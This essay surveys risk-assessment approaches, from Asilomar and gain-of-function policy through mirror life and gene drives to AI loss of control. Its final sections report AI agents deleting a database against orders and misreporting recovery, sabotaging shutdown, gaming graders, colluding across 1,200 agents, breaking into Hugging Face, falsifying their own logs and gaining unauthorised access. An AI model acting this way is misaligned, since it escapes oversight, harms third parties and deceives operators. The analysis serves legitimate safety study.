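In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They knew of no harm from the work, but they could not rule out that a bacterium carrying foreign genes would cause disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could resume. They graded experiments by estimated hazard and set precautions for each grade, such as sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. They advised against doing the most dangerous experiments for the time being. They wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

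The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. As researchers gained experience and the feared harms did not occur, NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger note in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* that laboratories still treat the guidelines as the benchmark for biosafety.

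Asilomar was a favourable case for continuous assessment. Scientists could investigate the danger inside contained laboratories, and an unnecessary restriction caused some delay but no permanent harm. Because the rules started out strict, later reviewers mostly had to loosen them, which is easier than tightening them. When the next major dispute began, the research was already under way.

### The gain-of-function dispute

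Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, and the dispute is about work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Supporters say this work can reveal which natural viruses are becoming dangerous and help people prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that an accident or theft could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent. Warmbrod (2023) reports in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* that "gain-of-function" has no standard definition, and that proposals range from stopping all such work to allowing most of it with good precautions.

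The dispute became public in 2011, after two research groups had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance of this kind of work starting a pandemic at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu groups, replied with a calculation for his own laboratory that implied less than one such event in about 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million and rest on different assumptions about how often laboratory workers become infected and how far an infection would then spread. There were too few good records to settle either point.

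In October 2014, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, after several accidents with other pathogens at federal laboratories. Minutes of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016) describe the pause as time for the board and the government to deliberate on risks, benefits and policy. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them resume.

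### The Gryphon analysis

NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon's eight-month study, summarised it in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). The firm used a different method for each of the study's three parts.

The assessment estimated the risks of accidents numerically. Analysts considered how a virus might get out of a laboratory, how likely the resulting infections were to escape local control, and how many people might then fall ill or die. They only partly quantified the risks of theft and deliberate misuse, because such acts have been too rare to estimate how often people will attempt them. They assessed benefits largely through published research and interviews, and considered whether safer methods could provide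 the same knowledge.

The study assessed a form of marginal risk by comparing research on modified viruses with research on the natural strains. Most modifications would add little to the danger of an accident, but a few could add a lot, chiefly those that made a virus spread more easily or evade existing immunity. The clearest near-term benefit was in making flu vaccines, because manufacturers need viruses that grow well.

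Gryphon could not estimate the absolute risk because basic data on laboratory accidents were missing. This gap is serious because a modification that makes a pandemic ten times as likely might raise the yearly risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million, which most people would accept for a useful vaccine, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which most would not. The firm also could not put vaccines and surveillance on the same scale as expected deaths. The analysis could therefore rank experiments but not show whether any was worth doing.

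Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that outsiders had less than a month to comment on Gryphon's thousand-page report, and he examined only the chapter on accidents. NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) lists discussion questions for the advisory board's January 2016 meeting, including whether Gryphon had overstated or understated particular risks and benefits. That May, the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. Studies of how people make mistakes in laboratories could have provided much of the missing accident data, but the government did not wait for that research before making its next decision.

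### From review to prohibition

In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a review framework. Before the Department of Health and Human Services funded work expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, a panel of officials would judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. The agency funding the research decided which proposals to refer, and the framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. Because the panel worked largely in private, outsiders could not tell whether it had reviewed so few projects because very few were dangerous or because other dangerous ones had been missed.

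A broader policy followed in May 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that institutions had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In September, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) found that the deadlines had passed without a new policy, and reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

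The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. As Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains, earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one considers the possible consequences of the work. It has two tiers:

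- Federal agencies may not fund research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways and could seriously harm society.
- Agencies may fund research that only might have such results, but a single independent body must first review it and recommend whether to go ahead.

The reviewers mainly check that a project does not belong in the banned tier. Researchers must submit a plan for reducing the risk, but under the policy it cannot be a plan for doing banned work safely. The ban resembles the fixed limits for nuclear reactors, but it still involves some weighing, because a footnote to the definition of banned research calls for weighing possible medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Two reviewers who agree on the science could still classify a vaccine project differently if they disagree about the vaccine's value.

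The policy has many features of continuous assessment. Researchers must keep evaluating their projects, and if one may have become the kind of dangerous research that is banned, they must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Their institution must check each approved project at least once a year. The White House science office must review the whole policy at least every four years, taking account of new technology.

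Much still depends on researchers classifying their own work correctly, although a cautious answer could cost them a grant. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous, and a false one can cost up to five years of federal funding. That is a stronger check than the 2017 framework had. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, so a company that takes no federal money could legally do research that a university cannot. The government says a ban would require legislation.

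The ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, objects to the breadth of the ban. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society warns that stopping these kinds of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, calls for investment in safer facilities and training instead. That approach could be right for some projects, but nobody can say how much risk it would remove without better data on accidents.

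The government was to set up the independent body by 18 October 2026 and issue guidance to institutions by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees. Until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists, the 2025 order suspends even research that might later pass review. American policy has moved from a pause in 2014 to another suspension in 2025, and no one has yet measured the absolute risk of an accident, which is the main quantity in dispute.

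### Mirror life

Scientists assessed the risks and benefits of mirror life before the technology existed. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life in small steps, but scientists might eventually be able to build a mirror bacterium.

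Mirror organisms once seemed attractive partly because they sounded safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined them as a separate industrial biology that would not interact with other life. Natural viruses could not infect them, for instance, so they might produce drugs reliably. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who hoped to design mirror cells.

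In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, advised against it in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the reversed molecules that would isolate such bacteria from other life could also make them uncontrollable. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to reversed ones. Bacteria often get through the skin or the gut, and the body normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, infections might kill people, animals and plants of many species. Outdoors, the bacteria would be safe from the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria and perhaps from many predators. The scientists, most of whom were sceptical at first, cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

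They consider the harm irreversible. Mirror antibiotics might treat some patients, and breeding might protect some crops, but neither could remove the bacteria from soils and oceans, where they would continue to evolve. Containment does not solve the problem either, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and once someone had made a strain designed not to survive outside the laboratory, others could remove the safeguards fairly easily.

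The benefits, by contrast, are modest and mostly available in other ways. Mirror proteins may work as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror bacteria could help manufacture them, but chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror cells. Adamala and colleagues therefore want funders to refuse projects that aim to create mirror bacteria, and nobody to make complete sets of the bacteria's genes or proteins. They propose no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules.

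This reasoning does not need a precise probability. Suppose that mirror bacteria could make drugs worth $10 billion, and that other methods could supply $9 billion of that, so giving up the bacteria would cost $1 billion. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each, as US agencies do for American lives, makes human extinction a loss of $80 quadrillion. A 1 in 80 million chance of extinction would then cancel the $1 billion benefit. Such arithmetic would be worthless without a plausible way for the harm to happen, since anyone can imagine a remote catastrophe, but specialists in immunology and ecology have described in detail how mirror bacteria could cause this harm.

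Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who served on the US biosecurity board, reach a similar verdict with a simpler method. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), they apply three tests they had developed for gain-of-function research: whether the work addresses a problem that people need to solve to protect humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether its risks can be minimised. Most mirror molecules largely pass. Mirror organisms fail the first test because there are other ways to make the molecules. They fail the third because making commercial quantities under the highest level of containment would be impractical, and even a remote chance of escape matters if the result could be extinction.

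### The case against a moratorium

Other scientists think the danger has been exaggerated. In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit advised by several of the scientists who had issued the warning. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record participants' views that important evidence was missing and that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a mirror organism.

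Slides posted by the National Academies give a fuller case that the probability of catastrophe is "likely much lower than has been argued". According to the slides, most of the feared harm depends on the assumptions that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would fail to recognise it. But some single-celled predators eat almost anything of the right size, and some immune defences do not depend much on handedness. Mirror bacteria might also grow poorly, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. The slides recommend much more research before anyone considers a moratorium.

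These are good reasons to lower the estimate, and Imperiale and Casadevall agree that mammals would not be completely defenceless. But with benefits this small, the project would still not be justified unless the probability were many orders of magnitude lower. The slides' better argument is that a moratorium could also stop useful chemistry. If so, the benefits at stake include future medicines, diagnostic tests and farm products, which changes the balance of risks and benefits.

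Much of the disagreement is about where research should stop. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the argument over a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure cells use to build proteins. It could make drugs without any living cell, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody make one. Some workshop participants wanted clear technical milestones at which scientists would stop and reassess.

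Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty without creating anything dangerous, for example by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. Fady's organisation has listed low-risk questions, and its first computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence on immune evasion is less certain. None of this research requires a mirror organism, so waiting would let researchers learn more before deciding whether to create one.

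### Decisions before the technology arrives

Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the analysis and agreed with its key findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, posted by the United Nations University, rates the risks as low for mirror molecules and extraordinarily high for self-replicating mirror life. Several American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, while the United Kingdom's research funding agency only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse.

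According to Ireland, there was still no moratorium by February 2026. The US policy of July 2026 went further than most earlier measures by barring federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appeared in a footnote to this policy on pathogens, within twenty months of the scientific warning. Few people had a career or a business that depended on mirror bacteria, which must have helped. Nothing yet binds private laboratories or other countries.

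It is also unclear whether anyone still wants to create mirror life. Some of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody who did. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell. They add that others might try because they doubt the danger or believe they could control the organism as a weapon.

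Kalra and colleagues conclude that adaptive governance, in which rules change as evidence comes in, offers little protection against mirror life. There are few reliable early warnings, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, whatever it suspects others are doing, and to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China.

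This is a strong objection to relying on repeated assessment after a mirror organism exists, but repeated assessment is still useful before then. Current estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that AI may shorten that time, although models still have little data on mirror molecules to learn from. Adamala and colleagues want governments to review the safeguards regularly as new ways to create mirror life emerge. They would also reconsider their advice if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe.

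### Organisms that nobody can recall

Living organisms, unlike drugs, reproduce, so a population can recover after people destroy most of it. If a population of bacteria doubles every day and a clean-up kills 99.9% of it, the survivors will restore the original number in about ten days. Losing control of an organism that multiplies in the wild is the biological counterpart of losing control of an AI system, although the organism needs no intelligence or goals to escape.

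Gene drives pose this problem in a form that researchers have tried to manage by design. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Scientists hope to use one to make malaria mosquitoes infertile or unable to carry the parasite. Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population carry a perfect drive that does not harm its carriers, and that the insects mate at random. After n generations the share is

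1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ)

which is 28% after five generations and over 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1%. A release of a few insects could therefore change a whole species, including in countries that never agreed to it.

Even a small field trial of such a drive may be almost as risky as full use. Scientists have proposed two remedies. The first is staged release, in which they start in laboratory cages, move to an isolated site such as an island, and expand only if each stage goes well. *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies, supported this kind of phased testing and found too little evidence at the time to justify releasing gene drives into the environment.

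The other remedy is to build limits into the drive. A threshold-dependent drive spreads only if its carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. If the threshold were 30%, a few mosquitoes that strayed across a border could not establish the drive there, and people could reverse a release by adding enough ordinary mosquitoes to bring the carriers' share below 30%. A "daisy-chain" drive has several parts, each of which makes the next one spread. Nothing drives the first part, so it gradually disappears, and the others then stop spreading.

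These designs make the possible harm depend on the size of the release again, so a trial can be both small and informative. They also reduce the benefit, since people must release more insects, and do so repeatedly if the drive fades. The limits may also fail, for example if a mutation disables part of a drive. A trial on one island cannot show everything that would happen across a continent.

Even so, the case for gene drives is stronger than the case for mirror bacteria. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and existing methods have not ended it. If a drive would work, a long delay could mean many more deaths. Mirror bacteria offer no comparable benefit, and Adamala and colleagues do not think any built-in limit could make them safe enough.

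### AI in biology

AI could increase both the benefits and the risks in all these assessments, by helping scientists find drugs and vaccines or by helping someone make a pathogen. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report from the US National Academies, found that AI tools could already design fairly simple things such as proteins, including toxins, but could not design an entirely new virus, partly because they lacked suitable data. Anyone with a harmful design would still have to make it in a laboratory. The report recommended that the government invest in AI for biology and watch for developments, such as new datasets, that would call for a fresh assessment.

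That advice soon proved useful. In September 2025 researchers in California reported that AI had designed complete genomes for working viruses. The viruses infected only bacteria and the researchers had started from a known natural virus, so the result did not refute the committee, but it showed that a statement about what AI cannot do in biology may need revision within months. A four-year review cycle is too slow for this, so the US policy of July 2026 sets up a group of officials to monitor AI and biology. The policy mostly leaves purely computational research alone, and its restrictions begin when someone proposes to create a dangerous organism from a design. AI developers set their own thresholds for biological risk.

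Most of the attention to biological risks from AI has gone to deliberate misuse. In August 2026 GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argued that accidents deserve more attention. Laboratory accidents are frequent, though usually less serious than an attack would be. AI is likely to increase the number of experiments and to draw in well-meaning hobbyists and laboratories that may lack proper training and equipment.

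Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident each year, so two accidents are expected annually. If AI brings in another 2,000 laboratories that are twice as accident-prone, the expected number rises to ten. AI might also make experiments safer, for instance by warning users of mistakes, so the total could rise by less or even fall. Nobody has the data to tell, and the same lack of data kept Gryphon from estimating absolute risk a decade earlier.

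GovAI proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology. It also wants developers to require proof of good safety practice before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities, and it wants funders and insurers to consider safety standards. Automated laboratories would need rules for when to pause for human review. The registry would be the most useful of these for later assessments, but a laboratory that reports an accident may lose funding or face an investigation. Doctors have less to lose by reporting a drug's side effects, and they still fail to report most of them. A registry would probably produce usable figures only if it protected laboratories that report their own mistakes.

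## How does loss of human control enter these assessments?

Governments and developers often treat loss of control as a separate risk because an AI system, unlike an escaped bacterium, might plan around the people trying to contain it. Governments and developers disagree about what loss of control includes, which affects which incidents they count and how early they act.

### Competing definitions

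The definition given earlier, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, depends on whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly covers the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition requires the loss to be permanent.

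The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for planning emergency responses.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, divides loss of control into three degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 concrete scenarios, which they compared by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

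The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a system straying so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). It also distinguishes losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over their decisions.

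Here is how the definitions seem to apply to three invented cases:

| Definition | An agent deletes files against orders until staff stop it an hour later | A government can no longer collect taxes without AI | A system copies itself worldwide and nobody can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Yes, briefly | Unclear | Yes |
| EU code | Yes, briefly | Unclear | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | Unclear | Yes |
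| Apollo Research | Deviation | Outside its scope | Bounded or strict, depending on the harm |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Warning sign | Yes, control lost *to* AI | Yes, control lost *of* AI |

The tax case is the hardest to classify. The AI may have obeyed every order, and testing it might reveal no fault. Yet the government could not withdraw the system without losing its revenue, even if a later review found that it should. Stix and colleagues leave out this kind of gradual disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

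*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes most work on the subject for not defining control, and argues that control includes deciding what one wants as well as getting it. On that view, ministers could lose control to an obedient AI adviser if they adopted whatever goals it suggested. This is a real possibility, but assessors would struggle to measure it because they would have to distinguish undue influence from good advice.

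A broad definition of loss of control captures early warnings but may cause false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry that people will "cry wolf" over minor failures and that the public will then dismiss the whole risk. With a narrow definition, officials may have nothing to count until it is too late to respond. Apollo's degrees of loss of control avoid much of these problems, because officials can record a deviation without treating it as an emergency.

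### Thresholds, indicators and safety arguments

Many developers handle loss of control with a capability threshold. They name an ability that could let a model escape control, test each new model for it, and add safeguards once a model has it. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

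The EU code also relies on thresholds, since developers who sign it must define levels of risk by what a model can do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers must repeat the process until each risk is acceptable. They also agree to assess risk throughout a model's life and to keep checking whether their safeguards work.

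Developers can repeat a capability test for every model, which suits continuous assessment. But a model may have a dangerous ability and never use it, or cause trouble through an ability that nobody thought to test. Stix and colleagues think the science of capabilities and tendencies is too immature to support regulation by itself. They would start with what developers can already control, such as where a system runs, what tools it has and what it may do.

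Analysts can also watch for warning indicators, which are behaviours that suggest control is weakening. They look for these in real use as well as in tests, so they may notice a danger that no capability test covers.

A developer can also argue that a system lacks the ability, the tendency or the opportunity to escape control. This argument often forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the developer firmly establishes that any one of the three is missing, the other two matter much less.

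METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* used this approach to assess the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were running internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments robust against a determined effort to shut them down. This conclusion depends on a limit to the agents' abilities, so it could stop being true as models improve. METR did not assess ways AI might undermine human control indirectly.

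The three parts of the argument also depend on one another. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having the ability to escape, a 10% chance of having the tendency and a 10% chance of getting an opportunity. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5%. If any system with the ability can create its own opportunity, the chance is 5%.

### The indicators method in practice

Intelligence agencies developed "indications and warning" during the Cold War to anticipate attacks by watching for signs such as troop movements. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply it to AI. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

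- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to obey
- deception
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drift, or the gradual weakening of safe behaviour.

They then rate the situation from Level 0, where nobody has observed any indications, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. Their scale also marks a point beyond which people cannot restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

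One of their examples is an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. They say the assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the deleted data could not be restored.

The first step is to match this behaviour to the indicators, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. The second step is to assign a level, which they do not do for this case. An isolated incident in real use fits Level 2, but two indicators in the same system fit Level 3. Level 4 includes concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in one case, all of which were present by their account. It also includes widespread incidents, which were not present. The scale does not make clear whether a case must meet every condition, so two analysts could agree on the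 facts and choose different levels.

The third step is to respond. The levels are supposed to help companies and officials agree on responses in advance, but the paper leaves specific measures to later publications. Until someone supplies them, the method provides warnings but no guidance on how to act on them.

The first step also involves guessing at motives. The assistant may have lied about the backup to hide its mistake, or it may have simply been wrong, since language models often state falsehoods confidently. These explanations call for different remedies. Researchers can sometimes distinguish between such explanations by repeating a test with different instructions. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, sabotage became less common, but some models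 still did it. Confusion about the instructions seems to explain some of the behaviour, but not all.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI working out what happened (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

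The trouble began mostly among agents that had impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. They soon worked out how to produce the correct codes without completing the tasks. But they believed the grading program would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they organised large projects to fool or tamper with it.

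One of these projects led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the grading worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents expected, so they could have passed with the codes they already had.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. One agent judged it malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to deceive people. Some agents accepted a higher risk of failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the rest. They also studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

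The known damage was limited. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents kept running on OpenAI's own computers and did not copy themselves out. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model that was mainly responsible.

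### What does the incident show?

In September 2026 the UN panel published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It covers May to July and notes that agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. No human directed the individual steps. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

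The brief distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. According to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, developers can often reduce random mistakes by making a system more competent, but greater competence can make a system more dangerous if it is consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The panel considers the break-in an example of misalignment because the agents worked together towards a goal that their developers had not given them.

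The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its timing or likelihood. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. It adds that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

Many people see the incident mainly as a failure of basic security, which the panel calls the default interpretation. The brief lists failures in network isolation, monitoring, the response, and how OpenAI handled passwords and other credentials. Recorded Future, a security company, points out that human attackers already used most of the same techniques. Saxe, a specialist, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but also expects people to look back on it as a turning point in AI safety.

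This reading explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, earlier models had met the same obstacle and stopped. A weakness that had been harmless with those models became dangerous with more capable or persistent ones. Companies therefore need to reassess their security whenever they start testing a new model, even if the security has not changed.

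The design of the test also affects how far the incident generalizes. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. The vast majority of the agents in the attack, and perhaps all, came from this test. The incident is strong evidence that agents under this kind of pressure may break rules and cooperate to hide it, but much weaker evidence about how they behave during routine work such as answering email.

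The Institute rated the incident at Level 2, together with incidents involving Anthropic's models and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, because the agents had affected real systems and all the incidents involved unauthorised acquisition of resources. But it identified goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case, and two indicators in one system fit Level 3. Three weeks later, METR published its evidence that agents had falsified records, which is a sign of concealment. A continuous scheme would require reconsidering the rating in light of that evidence.

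### Can this risk be weighed like the others?

The main argument against weighing loss of control like any other risk is that losing control may remove people's ability to correct the harm. When natalizumab caused fatal brain infections, its manufacturer could suspend sales and regulators could later restrict its use. If AI systems controlled the computers and institutions that people needed to respond, people might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it, which would make further assessment pointless.

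*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes futures in which people survive but cannot regain control, and in which bad conditions last indefinitely. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that permanent disempowerment is possible and that a global catastrophe could occur within one to ten years.

Losing the ability to correct mistakes would be harmful even if the AI did no other damage. Suppose that society makes a serious mistake every ten years, and that each mistake does 10 units of harm a year until somebody corrects it. If people correct each one after a year, five mistakes over 50 years do 50 units of harm in total. If nobody can correct them, the first lasts 50 years, the second 40 years and so on, for a total of 1,500 units.

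Assessors could still include that estimate in their calculations, as Jones does with extinction, so the argument does not prove that loss of control is impossible to weigh. It does show that the estimate has to be good enough the first time if the loss would be permanent. Assessors can usually start with a rough estimate and improve it later, as when a regulator approves a drug and learns more about its risks as patients use it.

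Repeated approvals also let small risks accumulate. If each new AI system has a 0.5% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, 20 such systems together have a chance of almost 10%. Reviewers who consider one system at a time might accept all of them. A clean record would not be very reassuring either, because even if each system carried a 10% risk, there would be a 12% chance of getting through 20 of them without a permanent loss of control. Apollo Research likewise argues that nobody can infer safety from the absence of incidents, and that each change in a system's abilities or surroundings brings a new risk of failure.

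Control comes in degrees, and even a partial loss can reverse a decision. In the earlier two-period example, early adoption was better than waiting only if an attempt to withdraw the technology was more likely to succeed than to fail. Growing dependence on an AI system, or resistance from it, could make failure at least as likely as success, even if people never lost control completely.

This suggests that assessors can list loss of control as a possible catastrophe, but should also estimate the chance that people could still correct each of the other harms. For AI tutors, that means asking whether schools could still stop using them.

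Another reply is that people can reverse partial losses of control and learn from them. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since OpenAI regained control, outside researchers studied what had happened, and other developers could check their own systems for similar weaknesses. The agents also made their attempt while people could still stop them, which is some evidence that people will get a warning before today's systems become uncontrollable.

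However, we cannot rely on getting such warnings. A more capable system might recognise that an early attempt would fail and behave well until an attempt was likely to succeed. Agents that falsify their records also damage the evidence reviewers need to notice a problem. And when people come to depend on AI gradually, they may be able to reverse each step for a while, but they may be unable to reverse all the steps together once the staff who knew the old methods have left.

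Apollo therefore recommends avoiding or delaying a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The malfunction need not involve a misaligned goal, so eliminating misaligned goals would not be enough to make such a state safe.

In practice, developers would not give any system so much access that one failure could be irreversible, however useful the access might be. Below that limit, they could weigh the benefits and risks of each permission separately. Letting the coding assistant change the live database might have saved its users some time, but restricting it to a copy would have protected their data with little loss of convenience. The benefits and risks of a permission like this are much easier to estimate than the probability that humanity loses control of AI. The limit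 itself is hard to set, especially when many systems with modest access could work together, as they did at OpenAI.

### Why is it so hard to track?

There are few incidents to learn from, and people disagree about what they imply. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommends continuing to monitor the abilities that could contribute to one. It notes that regulators have limited resources and set different priorities. For example, South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its work, while its American counterpart concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make it a security priority. Nobody has shown that 5% is the right figure, but the argument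 would also hold for much smaller probabilities.

Incidents can also go unnoticed. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. The incidents that the Institute analysed all involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may reflect which companies have looked for incidents and published their findings as much as which companies' models are dangerous. The UN panel warns that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

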